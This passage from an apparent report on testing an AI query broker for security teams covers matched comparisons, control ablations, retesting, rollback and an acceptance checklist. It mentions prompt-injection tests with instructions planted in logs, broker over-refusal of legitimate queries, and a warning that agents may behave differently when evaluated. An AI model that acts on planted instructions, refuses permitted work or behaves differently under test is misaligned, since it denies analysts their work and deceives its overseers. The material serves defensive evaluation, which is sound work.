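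Somebody who didn't write the policy should therefore spend a few days trying to defeat it. When they succeed, the engineers fix the fault and add the attack to the permanent tests. A perfect score on those tests shows only that old faults haven't returned, so the testers also need new attacks.

### A fair comparison

A broker could pass every safety test and still be less useful than a fixed library of saved queries. De La Cruz and colleagues propose a comparison that would show whether this is the case. Each analyst would solve matched cases by hand, with the fixed library, with unchecked model queries and with the full broker, while the logs, dates and scoring stay the same.

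Nobody can solve one case four times without remembering the answer, so the company needs four sets of similar cases. It also has to vary the order, because people improve with practice. With 24 cases and four groups of analysts, the schedule might be:

| | Cases 1–6 | Cases 7–12 | Cases 13–18 | Cases 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | By hand | Library | Unchecked model | Broker |
| Group B | Library | Broker | By hand | Unchecked model |
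| Group C | Unchecked model | By hand | Broker | Library |
| Group D | Broker | Unchecked model | Library | By hand |

Each method is tested on every set of cases and follows each of the other methods exactly once. With two analysts in each group, there would be 48 attempts per method. These could reveal a large difference in speed but not a rare leak, so the seeded requests test for leaks. The cases should include ambiguous questions and harmless administrative work as well as attacks. Unchecked queries should run on a test system with simulated attacks, not on the live logs. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which method produced them.

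The library may do better than its place in the comparison suggests. Elastic runs its fixed queries before any model because they are faster, use no model tokens and give consistent answers. If the library matches the broker on common questions, the company can use the model only for the rest.

The company should measure both protection and usefulness:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful access | Queries that returned rows or fields outside the case |
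| Missed blocks | Seeded unsafe requests that ran |
| Audit gaps | Searches without a complete broker record |
| Legitimate queries refused | Refused twins, plus real refusals that a reviewer later judged wrong |
| Waiting time | Median and slowest 5%, from request to result, including approval |
| Useful evidence found | Share of the known evidence recovered, and minutes to the first useful record |

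Combining wrongful access and wrongful refusals into one score would hide the choice managers have to make. For example, a stricter rule might cut wrongful access from four queries in 1,000 to one but raise wrongful refusals from 20 to 90.

### Removing one control at a time

If the broker performs well, the company still won't know which parts caused the result. De La Cruz and colleagues propose removing one control at a time and predicting the effect beforehand. They expect the model to refer to more columns that don't exist when it lacks the schema, and to write broader searches and break more rules when it lacks templates.

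A control can matter even if removing it alone changes nothing, because another control may do the same job. For example, the approved templates already contain date filters, so switching off the broker's date check might have no visible effect until somebody also removes the templates. Before deleting a control that seems useless, the company should test the system with that control and any that might duplicate it switched off together. These tests should also use invented data.

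### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the versions that the company tested. De La Cruz and colleagues call for new tests after model upgrades, schema refreshes and template changes. The company should also retest after a policy change.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | New errors on old questions, or less resistance to planted text | All drafting questions, several times each, and the prompt-injection tests |
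| Schema | A template fails, or a new value format makes it return nothing | A known event for every template that uses the table |
| Template | The query loses a condition or returns more than before | Its known events, expected output and date limits |
| Policy | A closed source opens, or routine work starts to need approval | All unsafe requests and their legitimate twins |

A new model can raise the average score while doing worse on some questions. Suppose the old model answered 240 of 300 questions correctly and the new one answers 246. The new model may have got 26 questions right that the old one missed, and missed 20 that the old one got right. If those 20 are all about email, the messaging team will want to know before the switch.

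Policy changes take less work to check. The company can put last month's 9,000 requests through the new rules without running any of the queries, then list each request whose outcome changed. Somebody should read every request that moved from "refuse" or "approve first" to "run automatically".

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn about permissions that software checks only at startup. To test for this, an administrator can remove a test user's access mid-session and see whether the next query still runs.

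### Rolling back

The company should save the model version, prompt, schema description, templates and policy as one numbered release, because an old template may not work with a newer schema. If a release goes wrong, the team can:

1. Switch off model-written queries and cancel the tool's open sessions.
2. Let analysts continue with the fixed library and their own queries.
3. Restore the last accepted release and rerun its tests.
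4. List every search that ran under the faulty release, and reopen any case that somebody closed because of one.

The model provider may have withdrawn the old model, or the live schema may have changed since the last release. The library and hand-written queries may then be the only fallback for some weeks, so analysts need to keep practising with both.

### Results from working security teams

Most of the field results from 2025 and 2026 come from companies that sell AI tools for SOCs, and the largest claims concern speed. Besides Elastic's drop from 30 minutes to under three, the vendor Exaforce claims in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* that one customer cut its average investigation time by 95%. Prophet Security's *One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows* (2026) describes a survey of 250 professionals in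 which 72% of those already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter.

These figures may be accurate, but a tool that closes cases too early would also save time. None of the three vendors reports a matched comparison or how often the faster investigations reached the right answer.

Using AI more doesn't guarantee better coverage. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which British firms had the highest AI adoption and the lowest investigation coverage. Dropzone, which sells autonomous tools, blames chatbots that work only when somebody is using them. In *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), a survey commissioned by another vendor, Crogl, 44% of respondents called AI in the SOC highly effective at reducing threats.

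The analyst firm Gartner forecasts that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028 but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements "without structured evaluation", according to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026). The article relies heavily on Prophet's survey. Although the forecast is only a prediction, it is a reasonable argument for testing.

Security leaders seem to want much the same evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a survey by the vendor Strike48 of 534 leaders. Agents were in use at 74% of their SOCs, but 47% kept people approving or carrying out the actions. Before trusting agents with more autonomy, 57% wanted proven accuracy in their own environment, and 46% wanted software rather than instructions to enforce the limits.

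None of these reports counts wrongful access, missed blocks or audit gaps, so a company that runs the tests above will have little to compare its numbers with.

### An acceptance checklist

This list builds on the evidence that De La Cruz and colleagues require before production. The three offline targets are theirs, and the other numbers are starting points for the invented company. A named person signs each line, and the project stays at its current stage until every line is met.

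| Area | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| Need | The fixed library alone did clearly worse on the matched cases |
| Access | A test user reached only the listed tables and fields, and lost access mid-session when an administrator removed it |
| Identity | The broker's account cannot write to live systems, and the model holds no credentials |
| Drafts | At least 95% were schema-valid, and they found known events for 80% of questions (95% if novices will use them) |
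| Limits | Every query that ran had its required time filter and row limit |
| Blocks | None of at least 300 varied unsafe requests ran |
| Legitimate work | The broker refused no more than 2% of the legitimate twins |
| Planted text | No instruction in a log caused an unapproved query or an outgoing message |
| Approval | Approvers caught the seeded bad requests and answered routine ones within 30 minutes |
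| Record | Someone outside the team reconstructed ten randomly chosen queries |
| Cost | Spending stayed within budget for 20 working days |
| People | Every table, template and policy has an owner, and analysts have practised rejecting bad drafts |
| Rollback | The team restored the previous release within 15 minutes in a drill |
| Remaining risk | A named executive accepted it in writing |

### Warning signs after launch

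The seeded requests should continue after launch, a few each week, mixed in with ordinary work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so the requests shouldn't look like tests.

A rising override rate is one sign of trouble. Overrides include raised limits, emergency access and refused queries that an analyst reruns by hand. If they grow from 2% of requests to 8% in a quarter, either the broker is refusing legitimate work or people have learned how to get around it. Reading 30 of the overrides should show which is happening.

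Near-total approval is a warning sign if approvers also accept the seeded bad requests. Approvers' confidence is little help in judging how well they review. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* reports a survey by the vendor Swimlane in which 92% of security professionals were confident they could spot a wrong or incomplete AI recommendation, but the survey didn't test whether they could. An approver who catches all ten seeded requests might still miss about a quarter in the long run, so the company should combine several months of results before judging anyone.

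Temporary exceptions can also become permanent if analysts renew them every week. As exceptions accumulate, the written policy no longer describes what the tool can access.

The last sign is analysts bypassing the broker, which may not appear in its log. When the approved route is slow, analysts paste alerts into an outside chatbot and run its queries by hand. Brokered requests then fall while the total number of searches stays the same. Many companies would struggle to detect the leak itself. In Crogl's survey, only 36% believed they had a strong ability to detect whether AI tools were leaking data in new ways. The company should ask analysts, without threatening punishment, which tools they use and how long they wait for the broker. Blocking the chatbot's website may just move its use to personal phones, so the company should shorten the wait as well.
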